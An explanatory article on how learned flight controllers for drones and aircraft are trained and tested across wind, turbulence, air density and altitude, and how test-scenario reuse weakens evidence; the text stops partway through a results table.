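# Testing learned flight controllers across weather, altitude and aircraft, and how overfitting to test scenarios weakens the evidence

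## What a learned flight controller is and what a flight test can show

A flight controller is software that reads an aircraft's sensors and commands its motors or control surfaces many times a second to hold its attitude, position or course. Engineers have traditionally built classical controllers, which they derive from equations of motion and tune by hand or by a standard procedure. The best-known kind is the PID controller, which computes each command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In a learned flight controller, a neural network does some or all of this work, and training, usually in simulation, sets the network's parameters. The trained function from observations to commands is called the policy.

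An engineer can work out a good deal about a classical controller through mathematical analysis. Neural networks are much harder to analyze this way, even tiny ones such as the 2,084-parameter policy in *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025). The evidence for trusting a learned controller therefore comes largely from test flights, both simulated and real.

### Holding position in wind

A quadrotor has four rotors and no means of pushing itself sideways. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes how the four thrusts move the aircraft. Their sum lifts it, a difference between the left and right rotors rolls it, a difference between the front and rear rotors pitches it, and a difference between the two pairs of opposite rotors turns it about its vertical axis. To hover over one spot in a steady wind, the quadrotor must lean into the wind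 so that the horizontal part of its thrust cancels the drag.

Suppose the wind has pushed the aircraft ten centimetres off its spot. The sensors measure its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. The policy uses these readings to compute new commands, which speed up the downwind rotor and slow the upwind one. The motors take a moment to respond. In the model that *E2E-Fly* (2026) uses, a rotor's speed changes at a rate proportional to its difference from the commanded speed, and thrust is a quadratic function of rotor speed. The aircraft tilts, the drift slows, and the loop repeats with new sensor readings.

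If drag equals a tenth of the aircraft's weight, the aircraft must lean about 6 degrees, and its rotors need only half a percent more thrust than in calm air. If the wind speed doubles and drag grows with its square, drag quadruples, the lean rises to about 22 degrees, and the rotors need nearly 8 percent more thrust than in calm air. Thin air makes that extra thrust harder to produce. Good behaviour at one wind speed is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour at twice that speed. Real wind also fluctuates, and according to *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), turbulent winds comparable to a small aircraft's own airspeed can cause conventional feedback control to fail.

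### Which loops the network replaces

Engineers usually split this job into nested loops. An outer loop compares the aircraft's position with the target and calculates the required tilt and total thrust. A faster inner loop adjusts rotor speeds or control surfaces to produce that tilt. A planner outside both loops sets the route.

Neural networks are now used in several of these places. Most of the neural controllers that Eschmann and colleagues reviewed work in the outer loop. They output a total thrust and a set of rotation rates, which a classical controller turns into motor commands. The hovering controller in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works this way. *Model-Free versus Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Fixed-Wing UAV Attitude Control* (Olivares, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) used networks only for the inner loop of a simulated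 fixed-wing drone, where they tracked roll and pitch angles, and compared them with a PID controller. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) trained a cascaded controller for both the altitude and attitude of a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet. A newer group of controllers, including *RAPTOR*, is end-to-end, taking in position errors and outputting motor commands.

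Readers of a test result need to know which of these designs was flown. If a drone handles a weak motor while a classical rate controller runs beneath the network, the classical controller is partly responsible for that result.

### An old problem: gain scheduling

An aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, whether or not its controller is learned. In the standard model that Olivares and colleagues use, lift, drag and side force all scale with air density and with the square of airspeed. Doubling the airspeed roughly quadruples the force produced by the same elevator deflection, so a controller whose commands are the right size for a slow approach will overreact in fast flight.

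The classical approach is gain scheduling. Engineers choose a set of operating points, which are combinations of conditions such as speed and altitude, and tune a simple controller for each. In flight, the autopilot switches or blends between these controllers. Dally and van Kampen object that this method depends on knowing the aircraft's dynamics in advance, and a sudden failure changes those dynamics. In simulation, their trained controller completed a climbing turn in six failure cases, including a jammed rudder and icing.

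A gain schedule is a table, so a tester can look up the speeds and altitudes at which an engineer tuned the controller, then fly midway between them. A network's weights blend its responses to different conditions, so the closest substitute for the table is a record of the conditions sampled during training.

### What "AI pilot" usually means

The "AI pilot" in press reports is often not a learned control law. One example is Merlin Pilot, which the Boston company Merlin is testing on a Cessna Caravan. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) used the phrase for a demonstration flight of the system. A language model listened to a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio, and the aircraft began its turn after the test pilot said "Authorize". In Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026), Merlin's technology chief, Tim Burns,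 described the system's role as navigation, communication, repetitive tasks and continuous monitoring.

Merlin gives some information about its control law in a set of slides and a quarterly report. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), the slides by the company's senior certification manager, describes the product as an advanced autopilot and communication system that keeps the Caravan's conventional flight controls, and lists "Autopilot Gain Scheduling" among its functions. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Merlin says its intellectual property combines artificial intelligence with "traditional high-assurance flight controls".

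The machine learning that has come up in Merlin's certification is for language processing, not flight control. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* distinguishes the flight control computer, which directs the flight path, from the communication system, which turns spoken instructions into headings, altitudes and airspeeds. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) likewise ties the machine-learning issue paper, which Merlin closed with New Zealand's aviation authority, to language processing. In *Physical AI and the Future of Flight*, Merlin's chief executive, George (2026), makes the broader marketing claim that each flight adds training data and makes the whole system smarter, but doesn't explain how Merlin made the control law. These sources don't establish whether any part of the control law is learned, so Merlin's flights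 shouldn't count as evidence about learned flight controllers.

### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a simulator that models the aircraft and the air around it. At each time step, the policy receives the aircraft's state and chooses an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a formula computes a numerical reward. The policy's weights are random at first, and the simulated aircraft soon crashes. Over many steps, an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.

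The reward is where the designer states what good flying is. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to hover at a fixed point, and the reward at each step is

$$r = 4 - 30\|p\|^2 - 2\psi^2 - 3\|v\|^2 - 0.5\|\omega\|^2 - (\Delta T)^2 - 0.5\|\Delta\omega_{cmd}\|^2 - 100\,[\text{crash}]$$

Here $p$ is the distance from the target, $\psi$ the heading error, $v$ the velocity and $\omega$ the rate of rotation. The two terms with $\Delta$ penalise abrupt changes in the commands. The 4 is a bonus for staying in the air. A quadrotor that hovers motionless 10 centimetres from the target receives a reward of 3.7 per step. At about 37 centimetres, the position penalty cancels the bonus. Crossing a boundary at 60 centimetres counts as a crash and carries a penalty of 100. The researchers found these weights by trial. The formula has no wind term, so the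 policy can learn about wind only from the winds that the simulator supplied.

The algorithm also has to learn which earlier commands led to a crash, which it does by maximising the sum of present and discounted future rewards. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the hovering study, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. In Dally and van Kampen's method, a second network, the critic, estimates this discounted sum for each possible action, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. During training, the policy chooses its actions partly at random, which exposes it to alternatives. For evaluation, the researchers use the average action so that performance is consistent.

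Training can run on ordinary hardware. Eschmann and colleagues ran a million simulated steps in 31 minutes on a single core of a laptop processor, and their policy gained most of its flying ability within the first 100,000. The finished policy's weights stay fixed, but it carries a memory from one time step to the next, which lets it adjust its commands to an unfamiliar aircraft without further training.

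A policy trained in a simulator with fixed settings may work only under those settings. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which draws new values for settings such as mass, wind speed and motor delay from set ranges for each training flight. The policy must then perform well across all of those ranges. Eschmann and colleagues point out, however, that a policy without memory cannot tell a strong aircraft from a weak one. In a dangerous situation, it must therefore take whatever action would save the weakest aircraft in the range, even when the one it is flying could have continued the manoeuvre.

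Training also depends on chance. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, which determines things like the network's initial weights and the sequence of training conditions. Changing only the seed can produce a noticeably better or worse policy. Eschmann and colleagues describe it as common practice to train with many seeds and keep the best result. Their own training was stable enough to use one seed for 1,000 separate runs, which surprised them. When a developer reports the performance of one selected policy, readers have reason to ask how many others the same procedure produced.

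### From the flights flown to the flights intended

A scenario is one test flight, fully specified by its aircraft, weather, altitude, task and starting state. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the controller is meant to work (regulators call this the "operational design domain"). Coverage is how much of that domain a set of tests samples, including combinations of conditions.

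A held-out scenario is one that played no part in training or in any design choice. An out-of-range test goes beyond the conditions that training sampled. The operating domain can differ from the training range. For example, a manufacturer might train a policy in winds up to 8 metres per second and approve the quadrotor for winds up to 10. A flight at 9 is then out of range for the policy, but the customer is entitled to expect it to go well.

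*RAPTOR* reports tests inside and outside the training range. Nine of the real quadrotors were new to the policy but fell within the sampled ranges for properties such as motor delay and thrust-to-weight ratio, which is maximum thrust divided by weight. Eschmann and colleagues then tested outside the training range, using a quadrotor with a flexible frame and another whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than double the highest in training.

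Every test uses a sample of flights under chosen conditions to infer how a controller will perform on all flights under all the conditions it is intended for. That inference is weakest where the sample has gaps. For example, a drone may pass in strong wind at sea level and in calm air on a mountain, but those tests don't show whether it can hold position in strong wind on the mountain, where it needs extra thrust and has less available. In a milder example, Olivares and colleagues found that their best learned method tracked attitude more accurately than PID in air without turbulence or gusts. When they tested for wind disturbances specifically, the gains from reinforcement learning looked more limited than earlier work had suggested.

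The simulator may also be wrong. The 22-degree lean calculated above assumes that drag grows with the square of the wind speed, a scaling that *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* invokes. In the quadrotor model of *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, horizontal drag is proportional to the relative wind, so the same doubling of the wind would require a lean of only about 11 degrees. Both are approximations, and a policy trained and tested under the same one will score well whether or not that approximation matches the real aircraft. Testing the policy in a million more scenarios, even with new winds, won't expose the error if the same simulator generates them. Eschmann and colleagues say that policies specialised for a single environment are known to break down even under the small differences between simulation and reality.

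Some test scenarios have already influenced the controller's design. Sometimes this is done openly, as in drone racing, where Eschmann and colleagues say it has become standard to fit a policy to one particular track. It also happens when developers compare several policies on the same test flights and keep the winner, whose score is then partly due to luck. Even careful work like that of Eschmann and colleagues comes close to this. During training, they tracked their policy's progress on seven simulated quadrotors that were absent from the training set, and they used the same seven to compare policies built with different amounts of training data. If any design choice rested on those comparisons, the seven were no longer held out, even though the policy had never trained on them.

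## How air density, temperature and altitude change the control problem

Air gets thinner with altitude, so a drone's rotors have less to push against. Heat also thins air, so hot weather has some of the same effect as higher altitude. Temperature also directly affects motors, batteries and sensors, and cold can cause icing in cloud.

### From weather to force

Air density follows from pressure and temperature through the ideal gas law:

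$$\rho = \frac{p}{RT}$$

Here $p$ is the pressure in pascals, $T$ is the absolute temperature in kelvin, and $R$ is a constant, 287 J/(kg K) for dry air. The standard atmosphere, aviation's reference model, has a pressure of 101,325 pascals and a temperature of 15 °C at sea level, which give a density of 1.225 kg/m³.

Density then enters the lift $L$ of a wing, the moment $M$ that turns the aircraft in pitch, and the thrust $F$ of a rotor:

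$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 S C_L \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 S \bar{c}\, C_m \qquad F = k\rho\Omega^2$$

$V$ is the airspeed, $S$ the wing area, $\bar{c}$ the average front-to-back width of the wing and $\Omega$ the rotor speed. The coefficients $C_L$ and $C_m$ depend on the aircraft's shape, its angle to the airflow and the position of its control surfaces, while $k$ depends on the propeller. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$ is the dynamic pressure. Many drone simulators merge $k$ and $\rho$ into a single fixed thrust coefficient, so their calculated thrust does not change with air density.

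A tester can choose any two of pressure, temperature and density, and the gas law determines the third. At fixed pressure, warming the air from 15 to 35 °C lowers its density by 6.5 percent. A simulator that sampled temperature and density independently at a fixed pressure would produce physically impossible combinations.

Varying pressure as well as temperature can separate the effects of temperature from those of air density. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Performance in a Climate-Controlled Laboratory* (2021), Scanavino, Avi and colleagues tested a propeller and a complete quadrotor in a pressure and climate chamber at five temperatures and five pressures. Their 25 combinations included 40 °C at the air pressure found at 1,500 metres and −20 °C at the pressure found at 3,000 metres. The gas law gives densities of 0.94 and 0.96 kg/m³ for these two, so any large difference between their results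 would come mostly from temperature itself.

### A hot day at 2,000 metres

Pressure altitude is the altitude at which the standard atmosphere has the measured pressure. Density altitude, which is used in some certification tests, is the equivalent for density. At a pressure altitude of 2,000 metres and a temperature of 35 °C, the pressure is about 79,500 pascals and the density is about 0.90 kg/m³, which corresponds to a density altitude of about 3,100 metres.

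AOPA, the American pilots' association, publishes a quick formula for density altitude, which adds 120 feet to the pressure altitude for each degree Celsius above the standard temperature. The standard temperature at 2,000 metres is 2 °C, so at 35 °C the formula gives about 10,500 feet, or 3,200 metres.

To hover, a quadrotor needs total thrust equal to its weight, so as air density $\rho$ falls, its rotor speed must rise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. The table compares the hot day with standard sea-level conditions, assuming the same maximum rotor speed and unchanged propeller and wing coefficients.

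| Quantity | Change from standard sea level |
|---|---|
| Air density | 1.225 to 0.90 kg/m³ (−27%) |
| Rotor speed needed to hover | +17% |
| Ideal power needed to hover | +17% |
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | 2.0 to 1.47 |
| Spare upward acceleration | 1.0 g to 0.47 g |
| True airspeed of a fixed-wing aircraft at equal dynamic pressure | +17% |
| Its control moment per degree of elevator | unchanged |
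| Its aerodynamic damping moment | −14% |

### Weaker commands and less thrust in reserve

Loop gain is how strongly a controller corrects a given error. Suppose the controller converts the thrust it needs into rotor speeds using the sea-level thrust coefficient. On the hot mountain, every rotor then delivers 27 percent less thrust than commanded, so the loop gain also falls by 27 percent.

One consequence is a steady error in height. For example, a controller might command 7 m/s² of extra upward acceleration for each metre the drone is below its target, with no term for accumulated error. To hover in the thin air, it must command 36 percent more thrust than the drone's weight, which it does only once the drone has sunk about half a metre. An accumulated-error term would remove the offset, and a policy with memory could learn to remove it.

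The drone also recovers from a tilt more slowly and with more overshoot. If $\sigma$ is the ratio of the actual density to the sea-level density, a simple controller acting on the tilt angle $\theta$ and its rate of change gives

$$\ddot{\theta} = -\sigma\,(K_p\theta + K_d\dot{\theta}), \qquad \omega_n = \sqrt{\sigma K_p}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{K_d}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{K_p}}$$

The engineer chose fixed gains $K_p$ and $K_d$. The natural frequency $\omega_n$ sets the speed of the response, and the damping ratio $\zeta$ determines how quickly oscillations die out. With $\sigma = 0.73$, $\omega_n$ and $\zeta$ both fall by about 14 percent. Motor lag reduces the stability margin further.

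Dense air has the opposite effect. At sea level and −20 °C, density is about 1.39 kg/m³, so a controller tuned on the hot mountain would have 55 percent more loop gain. Because motors respond with a delay, the excess gain can cause sustained oscillation. The same reasoning applies to a neural network controller near any one flight condition, because its commands usually change roughly in proportion to the error when errors are small.

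Reserve thrust shrinks faster than total thrust. A quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.0 can accelerate upwards at 1 g. If the ratio falls to 1.47, less than half of that acceleration is left for stopping a descent or resisting a downdraught. A drone whose ratio starts at 1.36 or below cannot hover on the hot mountain.

The loss matters less in a steady horizontal wind, because thin air also pushes less hard on the drone. The steepest lean at which the drone can hold its height falls from 60 to 47 degrees, but the strongest wind in which it can hold position falls by only about 8 percent, if drag is proportional to density and the square of wind speed. A test of vertical gusts or a fast descent would therefore expose the problem sooner than a test in steady wind.

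Wind tests at sea level may never reach the thrust limit. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), the learned policies never saturated thrust in 6,750 simulated flights, even in winds of 12 metres per second. This suggests that the simulated racing drone had ample thrust in reserve. The flights therefore don't show how a policy behaves when the reserve runs out, which is more likely on a loaded delivery drone.

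### Fixed-wing aircraft

A conventional airspeed indicator responds to dynamic pressure, so an aircraft at the same indicated speed flies faster through thinner air. On the hot mountain, its true airspeed is 17 percent higher. Lift and the loop gain from elevator to pitching moment depend on dynamic pressure, so both stay the same.

Natural damping does not. When the nose pitches up at a rate $q$, a tail at distance $l$ behind the centre of gravity moves down at speed $ql$. This changes the angle of the airflow at the tail by about $ql/V$ and produces a moment that opposes the rotation. The moment is proportional to

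$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 \cdot \frac{ql}{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V q l$$

Aerodynamic damping is proportional to $\rho V$, which varies with the square root of density at equal dynamic pressure. A 26 percent drop in density therefore reduces damping by about 14 percent, and the aircraft overshoots more unless the controller makes up the lost damping.

The effect on gust margin is mixed. A vertical gust of a given speed changes the wing's angle to the airflow by 14 percent less because the aircraft is flying faster. But drag is the same at equal dynamic pressure, so maintaining speed takes 17 percent more power, while a propeller or unboosted engine performs worse in the thin air.

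If a test instead keeps true airspeed fixed, lift, control moments and damping all fall by 27 percent, and the aircraft flies closer to its stall. A test report therefore needs to state which speed the tester kept constant. When the elevator is as effective as before, a policy's true airspeed input is 17 percent higher, but a dynamic pressure input is unchanged.

### Measurements in a pressure chamber

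Scanavino and colleagues tested a 15-inch carbon-fibre propeller, then a quadrotor with four of these propellers and a maximum take-off weight of 1.7 kilograms. They fixed each to a load cell and ran it at four throttle settings, at pressures corresponding to altitudes from sea level to 6,000 metres.

At 20 °C, a thrust of 6.5 newtons took 66 percent throttle at sea level and almost full throttle at 6,000 metres. The rotor had to turn up to 50 percent faster and needed 60 percent more mechanical power. The density formula alone predicts an increase in rotor speed of about 47 percent.

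The remaining difference is consistent with a second effect that Scanavino and colleagues measured. The Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air flowing over a blade, falls in thin or warm air. At low Reynolds numbers, the airflow separates from part of the blade and the propeller loses more thrust than the lower density alone would cause. Across the chamber's conditions, the thrust coefficient ranged from 8 percent below its reference value to 10 percent above. The hot-day figures above ignore this effect, so they slightly understate the loss. However, the motors spun faster at full throttle in thin air because the air resisted them less, which recovers some thrust if the motor and battery allow it.

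The motors also took longer to respond. With the throttle cut, air resistance slows a rotor, and the researchers derived a time constant for this:

$$\tau = \frac{2J}{\rho\, C_Q D^5 \Omega_0}$$

$J$ is the inertia of the motor and propeller, $C_Q$ the torque coefficient, $D$ the propeller diameter and $\Omega_0$ the starting speed. On the hot mountain, the time constant is 36 percent longer from the same starting speed and 17 percent longer from the faster hover speed. Motor electronics that actively brake the rotor would reduce the difference. Training a policy with one fixed motor delay does not expose it to this difference.

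These measurements cast doubt on the broad claim in *Design Automation and Optimization Methodology for Electric Multicopter UAVs* (2019) that most multicopters cannot take off in high-altitude areas. By the thrust formula, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.0 can hover until air density has halved, at around 6,600 metres in the standard atmosphere. It would have no spare thrust for control at that altitude, so it would need to stay well below it.

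### Motors, batteries, sensors and ice

Cold air is denser, which helps the propeller, but the cold also makes the motor less efficient. Scanavino and colleagues found that the combined resistance of the motor and its speed controller was 15 percent lower at −40 °C than at room temperature. However, the motor needed more current to spin without a propeller, which the researchers attribute to greater friction. The added friction outweighed the lower resistance, so efficiency fell.

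The motors ran on a fixed 16.8-volt supply, so the results leave out battery effects. Cold raises a lithium battery's internal resistance, so its voltage drops further when the motors draw a heavy current. Lower voltage reduces the rotors' top speed. Because thrust varies with the square of rotor speed, a 5 percent loss of top speed removes about 10 percent of maximum thrust.

*Drone-Based Antenna Measurement System with Optimized Positioning and ASPIRE-Based NF-FF Transformation* (2026) compares a planned flight at 41 °C in Ahmedabad with bench conditions at 9.2 °C. The hotter air is 10 percent less dense, so hovering takes 5.5 percent more power. With an assumed 5 percent loss of battery capacity, the calculated flight time is 23.1 minutes. The estimated motor case temperature is 85 °C, which is 45 °C below the limit of the motor's coating. These are design calculations that a test flight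 would have to confirm.

Sensor errors give the policy false information about the aircraft's state. A barometric altimeter converts pressure into height by assuming standard temperatures. In air 33 degrees warmer than standard, as on the hot mountain, a climb that the altimeter shows as 100 metres is actually about 112 metres. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can also drift as they warm or cool. Eurac Research, which runs the chamber, says it can test how climate affects a drone's sensors there.

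Ice needs liquid water as well as cold, so a dry test at −40 °C can't replace an icing test. In *UAV Icing Trials*, David Du Mutel de Pierrepont Franzetti, Avi and colleagues tested propellers in an icing wind tunnel at −2 and −12 °C, varying the droplet size and the amount of water in the air. Scanavino and colleagues review earlier research which found that ice reduces a propeller's thrust coefficient and efficiency, with results that are hard to predict.

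Dally and van Kampen simulated icing on their jet using estimates that ice cuts the wing's maximum lift coefficient by 30 percent and adds 0.06 to its drag coefficient. Real ice can also build up unevenly, add weight and block sensors. The policy's successful icing run is evidence that it tolerates lost lift and added drag, but not that it tolerates these other effects.

### Learned controllers in thin air

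Direct tests are rare. Dally and van Kampen trained their policy at one starting condition, 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second, and report that it was robust to others in simulation. The part that controls attitude has nine inputs: three tracking errors, three control-surface positions and three rotation rates. Airspeed, altitude and density are absent, so the policy can detect thin air only from how the aircraft responds. It outputs changes in control-surface position, which helps because it can keep adding deflection while an error persists.

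In the Delft master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) compared learned controllers with a PID controller over a wider range, using simulated models of a Cessna Citation at 38 and 230 percent of the training dynamic pressure. At fixed true airspeed, the hot day at 2,000 metres corresponds to 73 percent, well inside that range. But dynamic pressure alone doesn't identify the density, because fast flight in thin air and slow flight in dense air can have the same dynamic pressure and differ in damping.

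In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) flew a reinforcement learning controller on a real Citation II. Because the controller keeps learning during the flight, it can adjust to the air conditions it encounters, so the result does not support the use of a policy with fixed weights.

Jansen's earlier Delft thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2024), lists the end of gain scheduling among the benefits of reinforcement learning. Engineers no longer need to build a table of gains, but a fixed policy still has to learn the effects of density and speed from training or happen to tolerate them.

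Recent quadrotor studies seldom vary air density explicitly, but in principle they don't need to. Apart from the Reynolds effect, a quadrotor in thin air flies like a sea-level quadrotor with a smaller thrust coefficient, less drag and motors that respond more slowly. Training on such quadrotors would prepare a policy for altitude if it covered wide enough ranges of these parameters and varied them together. Eschmann and colleagues vary thrust curves, torque coefficients and motor delays over very wide ranges, so their policy is a promising candidate for flight at altitude.

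Narrower thrust ranges do not cover the hot-day example on their own. Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, recommends varying the thrust coefficient by 15 percent either way, which covers standard air up to about 1,700 metres. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10 percent, enough for about 1,100 metres. Tayal also varies mass by 20 percent, so an unusually heavy drone with weak rotors can have the same thrust-to-weight ratio as the hot-day example. If mass and thrust are drawn independently, that happens in about one training flight in 200.

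Other studies vary something that resembles part of the effect:

- *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) randomises gravity to prepare the policy for errors in thrust. Gravity of 13.4 m/s² would demand the same extra hover thrust as the hot mountain, but it would leave the rotors' turning moments at full strength.
- *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) varies air drag coefficients by 50 percent, which easily covers density's effect on drag but does nothing to thrust.
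- *RoVerFly* (2025) varies motor strength, along with mass, inertia and a suspended payload.
- Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, draw a separate effectiveness for each rotor. Thin air weakens all four together. With a range of 30 percent either way, the chance that all four fall to the hot-day level is about one in 100,000.

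In some simulators, lowering the air density alone would make thin air look easier to fly in, because it would weaken the wind's effect but leave rotor thrust unchanged. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, which simulates flights at up to 600 metres, fixes density at 1.225 kg/m³ in its drag formula and uses a separate constant for rotor thrust. Tayal's simulator likewise has density in its steady-wind formula and a separate thrust coefficient.

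The word "altitude" in a test description can also mislead. In *FALCON-S* (2026), learned controllers for fixed-wing aircraft and other airframes had to reach commanded altitudes from 20 to 100 metres. Standard air density changes by less than 1 percent over that range, so the test measures how well a controller reaches a height rather than how it handles thinner air.

Among flights with real drones, those that reduce the reserve of thrust come closest to reproducing thin air. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes flights of a 39-gram quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.9, outside the policy's training range. It was also tested in gusts of up to 2.5 metres per second and with a swinging 5-gram payload, which lowers the ratio to about 1.7. *SkyJEPA* (2026) describes changes to the payload and propellers of a 1.3-kilogram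 drone, which had a higher ratio of 4. Extra weight reduces the reserve much as thin air does, but it doesn't slow the motors or reduce drag.

A pressure chamber would change all of these together. Eurac Research's *Up to 9,000 m.a.s.l* describes the first free drone flights in the chamber, in conditions equivalent to altitudes of up to 9,000 metres. The manufacturer, MAVTech, had fitted more powerful motors and better propellers, and its latest model performed well with loads of up to 4 kilograms. A pilot flew the drones manually because the chamber has no GPS signal. Scanavino and colleagues had bypassed the autopilot on their quadrotor and set the throttle by remote control. Both sets of tests therefore show what the hardware can do in thin air, but neither tested a learned controller.

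## How wind and turbulence are modelled and what the experiments found

Air density barely changes during a short flight, but wind can change in under a second, so a simulator needs a rule that gives the wind's speed and direction at every place and moment. These rules range from a constant wind to a full computation of the airflow, and each exposes a policy to different disturbances.

*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, by Xun Huang of Peking University, measures how much the choice of wind model matters. Huang trained policies in still air and in four kinds of simulated wind, then tested each policy in all five conditions.

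### Steady wind and single gusts

The simplest model is a constant wind. Friction slows the air near the ground, so many simulators add shear, a change of wind with height. A common formula for it is the power law:

$$U(z) = U_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{z}{z_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$U(z)$ is the mean wind speed at height $z$, and $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the speed at a reference height, often 10 metres. With a typical exponent $\alpha$ of 1/7, a wind of 8 metres per second at 10 metres becomes 11.1 metres per second at 100 metres. If drag grows with the square of wind speed, it nearly doubles between those heights. Some simulators also gradually change the wind's direction with height, which meteorologists call veer.

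This wind model has no gusts, so a policy with memory can settle into one lean angle and stay there. A test in steady wind therefore gives little evidence of how quickly the policy reacts.

The 1-cosine gust tests the reaction to a sudden change:

$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{peak}}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(2\pi x/d)\bigr) \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le d$$

Here $x$ is how far the aircraft has flown into the gust, $w_{\text{peak}}$ is the peak speed and $d$ is the gust's length. The wind rises smoothly to its peak at the gust's midpoint, then falls. In a mean wind of 8 metres per second, a 5-metre gust passes a hovering drone in about 0.6 seconds. Huang's controllers issue 30 commands a second, so they can issue about nine before the peak. A 50-metre gust takes more than six seconds to pass.

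The formula takes little computation and is exactly repeatable, which makes it useful for comparing controllers. But it describes one isolated gust without rapid fluctuations. A tester who wants a second gust to hit while the drone is recovering from the first has to add it.

### Random turbulence

Two numbers describe most models of continuous turbulence. One is turbulence intensity, the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean. At a mean of 8 metres per second and an intensity of 10 percent, the standard deviation is 0.8 metres per second, so the wind speed is between 7.2 and 8.8 metres per second about two thirds of the time.

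The length scale is roughly the distance over which gusts stay correlated. With a length scale of 10 metres, a typical gust takes a little over a second to pass at that wind speed. Two winds of equal intensity can be quite different to fly in, because short gusts require quicker corrections than long ones, which build slowly.

A spectrum shows how the turbulence divides between long, slow gusts and short, fast ones. The von Kármán spectrum for fluctuations along the wind is

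$$\Phi(k) = \frac{2\sigma^2 L}{\pi}\,\bigl(1 + (1.339\,kL)^2\bigr)^{-5/6}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the wind speed, $L$ the length scale and $k$ the spatial frequency, which is higher for shorter gusts. The spectrum is nearly flat for gusts much longer than $L$. For much shorter ones it falls as $k^{-5/3}$, which matches measured turbulence. A simulator can produce such a wind by adding many waves with random phases.

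The Dryden model is an older approximation that passes random noise through simple filters. It is easier to run than the von Kármán model but contains less energy in short gusts. At high frequencies, a tenfold increase in frequency cuts the Dryden power by a factor of 100 and the von Kármán power by a factor of 46. Olivares and colleagues used Dryden turbulence for their fixed-wing drone and tested gusts separately.

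Both models assume that turbulence has the same statistics throughout a flight and that its fluctuations follow a bell curve, which makes very large gusts extremely rare. Real wind is patchier, with lulls, bursts and organised swirls that random phases do not reproduce. Some simulators also freeze the pattern of gusts, so the gusts never grow or decay. For example, in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Abdullah Al Tasim and Wei Sun of the University of Oklahoma generate a fixed cube of turbulence 1,200 metres on a side and sample it along the flight path.

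### Added vortices and computed airflow

Adding vortices and gust fronts to random turbulence can restore some of the missing structure. In the vortex model that Huang uses, the air is still at the centre, moves fastest near the edge of a core and slows with distance. A passing vortex pushes a drone from one side and then from the other. A gust front is a moving boundary across which the wind speed jumps. Huang chose the vortices to keep the overall turbulence intensity on target while making large, sudden gusts more common. The weakness is that the designer must choose the strength, width and frequency of these structures.

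Large-eddy simulation removes much of that guesswork by computing the airflow from the equations of fluid motion. It calculates the eddies larger than its grid cells and approximates the effect of smaller ones. Streaks and bursts then arise from the computed flow. Huang's simulation covered a volume 200 metres square and 100 metres high, with cells 0.78 metres wide. It took about 20 hours to produce the ten-minute recording used in the experiment. The mean wind stayed within 3.3 percent of the expected profile at every height Huang checked.

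Even this wind omits the smallest eddies that could twist the aircraft, because its cells are more than three times the drone's width. The recording consists of snapshots half a second apart, and interpolating between them smooths out faster changes. It also covers only one stretch of flat ground, with no buildings or rising warm air. Huang scaled the same recording up or down to produce other wind speeds.

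### Training in one wind and testing in another

Huang's main simulated aircraft was a 0.83-kilogram racing drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4.17, which had to hover at a height of 1 metre. For each of the five training conditions, Huang trained five policies that differed only in their random seed, each for a million steps. The policies commanded the motor speeds directly and received no measurement of the wind.

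The evaluation covered 7,290 flights in 27 test conditions, with mean winds up to 12 metres per second and turbulence intensities of 5 to 20 percent. A flight counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground, tilted more than 60 degrees or left the permitted area. The table gives crash rates in percent for one representative condition per wind model. The mean wind in these conditions was 8 metres per second, except in still air. Each entry for a learned controller combines 50 flights. The last column gives the root-mean-square position error.

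| Controller | Still air | Single gusts | Random turbulence | Vortices and fronts | Large-eddy simulation | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in still air | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.31 |
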